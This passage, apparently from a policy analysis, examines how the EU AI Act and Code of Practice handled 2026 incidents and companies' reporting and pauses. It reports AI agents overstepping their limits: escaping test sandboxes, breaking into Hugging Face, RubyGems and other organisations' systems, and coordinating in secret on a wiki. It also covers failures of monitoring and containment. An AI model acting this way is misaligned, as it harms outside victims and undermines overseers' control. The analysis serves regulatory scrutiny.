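| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 9 July | 20 July, by OpenAI's account | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | A notification before OpenAI's announcement |
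| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | During its review | 30 July | A notification before Anthropic's announcement |
| OpenAI: German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | Weeks before it said so | Late August; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Accounts conflict |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | May | Unknown | 11 September, from outside researchers | No formal report by 18 September |

OpenAI seems to have reported the Hugging Face incident on time. It concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, which would make the report due on 25 July. If OpenAI should have suspected its agents as soon as Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) dates to 16 July, the report was due on 21 July, the day OpenAI went public. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed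 them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI would therefore have been late only if it had reason to suspect its agents before 16 July. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed the notification but gave no details, so outsiders can't tell whether it contained everything the Code requires.

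Anthropic's case is harder to judge because the date it found the first break-in is not public. The first of the three happened in April, about three months before Anthropic noticed. That delay doesn't break the five-day rule, because the five days start only when the company knows of the incident. A company with poor monitoring therefore has longer to report than one that notices at once. But Article 55 also requires providers to keep track of serious incidents, and the AI Office could treat a long failure to notice one as a breach of that duty.

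Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to the Commission. On 7 September, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* said the Commission had confirmed receiving the report but would not say when it arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said OpenAI had not reported the incident. Infobae quotes Regnier as saying that the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI. He may have meant the earlier report about Hugging Face, or OpenAI may have sent something about the wiki that the Commission did not regard as a formal report.

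### Which of these were serious incidents

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so a breach counts only if it leads to another kind of harm, such as serious harm to property. The Code explicitly includes cybersecurity breaches, which is probably its most useful addition to the law for incidents like those of 2026.

The attack on Hugging Face fits that category well. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable under the Act too, but warn that future incidents may not be. Anthropic's three cases also involved unauthorised access to live systems, though whether each was "serious" depends on how much damage the models did.

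Whether OpenAI had to report the RubyGems incident is less clear. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. But the Code requires a report when there is reasonable suspicion, which OpenAI could have had without being able to confirm the claim, especially since the registry had to close to new users for four days. If OpenAI had evidence linking its agents to the malicious files, it should have reported the case. Soares goes further than Euractiv in writing that the Act required a report; Euractiv's article notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

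The wiki probably falls outside the reporting duty. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the Code's deadlines are for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit cleanly into either category. Under the Code, it would more naturally count as a near miss, which needs no separate report.

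How OpenAI classified each incident seems to have determined what it told officials. It treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and followed the usual procedure, but treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, similar to others it had already made public. The Code sets a deadline for reporting breaches but none for reporting a model that merely ignores its developer's intentions. Agents that coordinate in secret for seven weeks may be a better warning of losing control than a single break-in, but OpenAI could plausibly conclude that it didn't have to report them. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly.

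### Models still under internal test

There is also a dispute about whether the Act applies to these tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Several lawyers therefore think it doesn't cover a model that escapes from a laboratory test.

The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Regnier said that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say that current rules do not apply to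 the testing phase. Benifei nevertheless told Soares that the AI Office can already obtain access to models, evaluate them and require protections, but lacks political backing and staff. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus. He argues that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something goes on the market.

The Hugging Face case may not depend on this dispute. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, had already been released, so the exemption for models not yet on the market is a weak defence for it. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version without the usual safeguards, which no customer could use. But the Code asks companies to test a model's full abilities in this way, and it would be odd if a test the Code requires took the model outside the Code. This argument would not work for an attack carried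 out only by an unreleased model. For Anthropic's three organisations, Regnier's reasoning would also require an effect on the EU market.

Signatories have less room to rely on the exemption, because the Code requires them to start assessing a model's risks during training. The published version of OpenAI's Framework is narrower, covering models deployed externally and, only "in some cases", models used internally, where the risk comes from getting around oversight. Agents that break out of a test environment closely fit that description. If OpenAI excludes them, the provision for internal use covers very little, but if it includes them, the Framework already applied to all three of OpenAI's incidents and the company failed to carry it out.

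### Where the security duties fell short

The Code's security commitment is designed mainly to protect a model from people who want to steal it. It also lists sandboxes as a measure, but to reduce the risk of a model copying itself to outside systems. No account of these incidents describes a model doing that. The agents stayed on their developers' computers and used the internet to act elsewhere. A company could therefore secure its model weights as the Code requires and still let an agent attack an outsider.

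The framework OpenAI published in May 2026 lists sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections among its measures against insider threats. Less than two months later, the restriction failed. The Code may have encouraged OpenAI to write the measure down, but it does not appear to have led to a test that would have exposed the weakness.

Detection also failed. OpenAI's framework lists several ways it may learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, staff reports, and notification by regulators or the press. Hugging Face publicly described the attack on it four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. Outside researchers revealed the RubyGems case, and Anthropic appears to have searched its records only because of the incidents at OpenAI.

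### What the companies changed

The companies reacted quickly once the incidents were public. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access.

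The incidents explain these steps better than the Code does. Axios linked OpenAI's August changes to the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI named the agent's behaviour on 20 September as the trigger for the later pause. Anthropic's halt affected the kind of testing in which its models had got out. The Code's rule on unacceptable risk could have required similar measures, and the first pause came only 16 days after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, which may have encouraged caution. But a company that had accidentally attacked another would have had strong reasons to stop and investigate even without the Code.

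One of the changes, Anthropic's suspension of outside cyber tests after its incidents, is in tension with the Code's default of outside testing. A short halt to repair the test environment is sensible. But if Anthropic had needed to assess a new flagship model during that time, it would have had to get independent results another way or explain to the AI Office why it had none.

OpenAI also changed how it reports incidents. When it confirmed the wiki case, it said that it and the wider AI community "do not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). It promised a framework and published it on 16 September, along with further cases of misalignment. According to Euractiv, the framework is an internal procedure meant to speed up reporting.

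OpenAI's statement shows that the company did not regard the Code as a standard for cases like the wiki, even though it had been a signatory for a year and had told the public in May that it had procedures for reporting incidents to regulators. That view was reasonable, given how the Code treats near misses. The new framework therefore extends OpenAI's reporting beyond what the Code clearly requires, and OpenAI gave the incidents as its reason.

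### The requests of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents providers in their dealings with the regulator, so his date is probably more reliable than Mondaq's 29 August. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their Article 55 duties.

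Mondaq describes two sets of letters:

- **Safety and security.** These went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models, which the Commission has not named. It asked how they protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, how they arrange independent external evaluations, and how they monitor models after release.
- **Transparency and copyright.** These went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

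The second set has little to do with severe risks, but the first covers several of the Code's main safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). The Hugging Face attack had made that question urgent by the time the letters went out.

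According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system (a product built on a model), but it can be fined if it gives an incorrect or misleading reply. If the request is made by formal decision, the company can also be fined for an incomplete answer. If the same distinction holds for requests to model providers, the AI Office began with its mildest formal tool by sending simple requests.

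The companies' replies are not public. Regnier said in early October that the rules had already made providers hand over information, but declined to give details. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks. According to Constantin's summary of the report, which her outlet had not independently verified, both companies had volunteered documents, and the AI Office sent formal requests after judging those documents insufficient. It isn't clear whether these requests were new or the August ones, but they may well be the same, since Virkkunen said that week that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring, the subjects of the first August set.

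By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction. If the answers don't satisfy it, it can evaluate a model itself and ultimately restrict the model's availability in the EU or have the provider withdraw it. No such step had become public by early December. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also took a political approach, saying in September that she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss how to "pace" the technology.

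AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was also adding 38 people as enforcement began and can interview company employees during investigations. The office launched a confidential whistleblower tool, which the drafters of the safety chapter had recommended, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It had about 125 staff in October, which Benifei still considered too few for the task. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called information requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

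### Did the duties help?

The case against the Code is that its security and reporting duties had been in force for a year, yet they stopped none of these incidents and did not lead to prompt disclosure of most of them. Hugging Face found the intruder in its systems itself, and independent researchers found OpenAI's agents at RubyGems. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Digital SME Alliance, a trade group for smaller European technology companies, complaining that Europe had met the Hugging Face attack with silence.

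That criticism is fair about prevention, but every OpenAI and Anthropic incident in the table happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to issue fines. The incidents therefore show what companies did under a duty without penalties, and are weaker evidence of what they will do now.

The case for the Code rests on companies reporting incidents to the regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that in July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California has since added its own rules, but Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic both notified the Commission before they told the public. Anthropic's notification is the stronger evidence, because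 nobody outside the company was known to have noticed the three break-ins. OpenAI reported an attack that its victim had already announced, so it would have found it hard to stay silent for long.

That channel exists largely because of Article 55, which also binds Meta. The Commission has published a template for Article 55 reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code's five-day deadline and explicit mention of cybersecurity breaches probably made it easier for a company lawyer to conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but no company has said so.

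What officials see still depends partly on developers' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that in May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cyber model, while talks with Anthropic about Mythos moved more slowly. By late July, Anthropic had let the EU's cybersecurity agency examine Mythos, but it was still negotiating with the Commission over how to test the model without exposing sensitive information, a question that neither the Code nor the reporting duty settled.

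The claim that the Code gave the regulator useful documents is weaker. By August 2026 the AI Office should have held full Frameworks and Model Reports from the leading signatories, covering their security measures, outside tests and monitoring. It then sent the most advanced developers formal questions about the same subjects. It may have wanted proof that the companies were doing what the documents described, which would be a good use of them. But if Euronews is right that the material OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered was insufficient, the documents the Office already had did not explain how the agents had got out.
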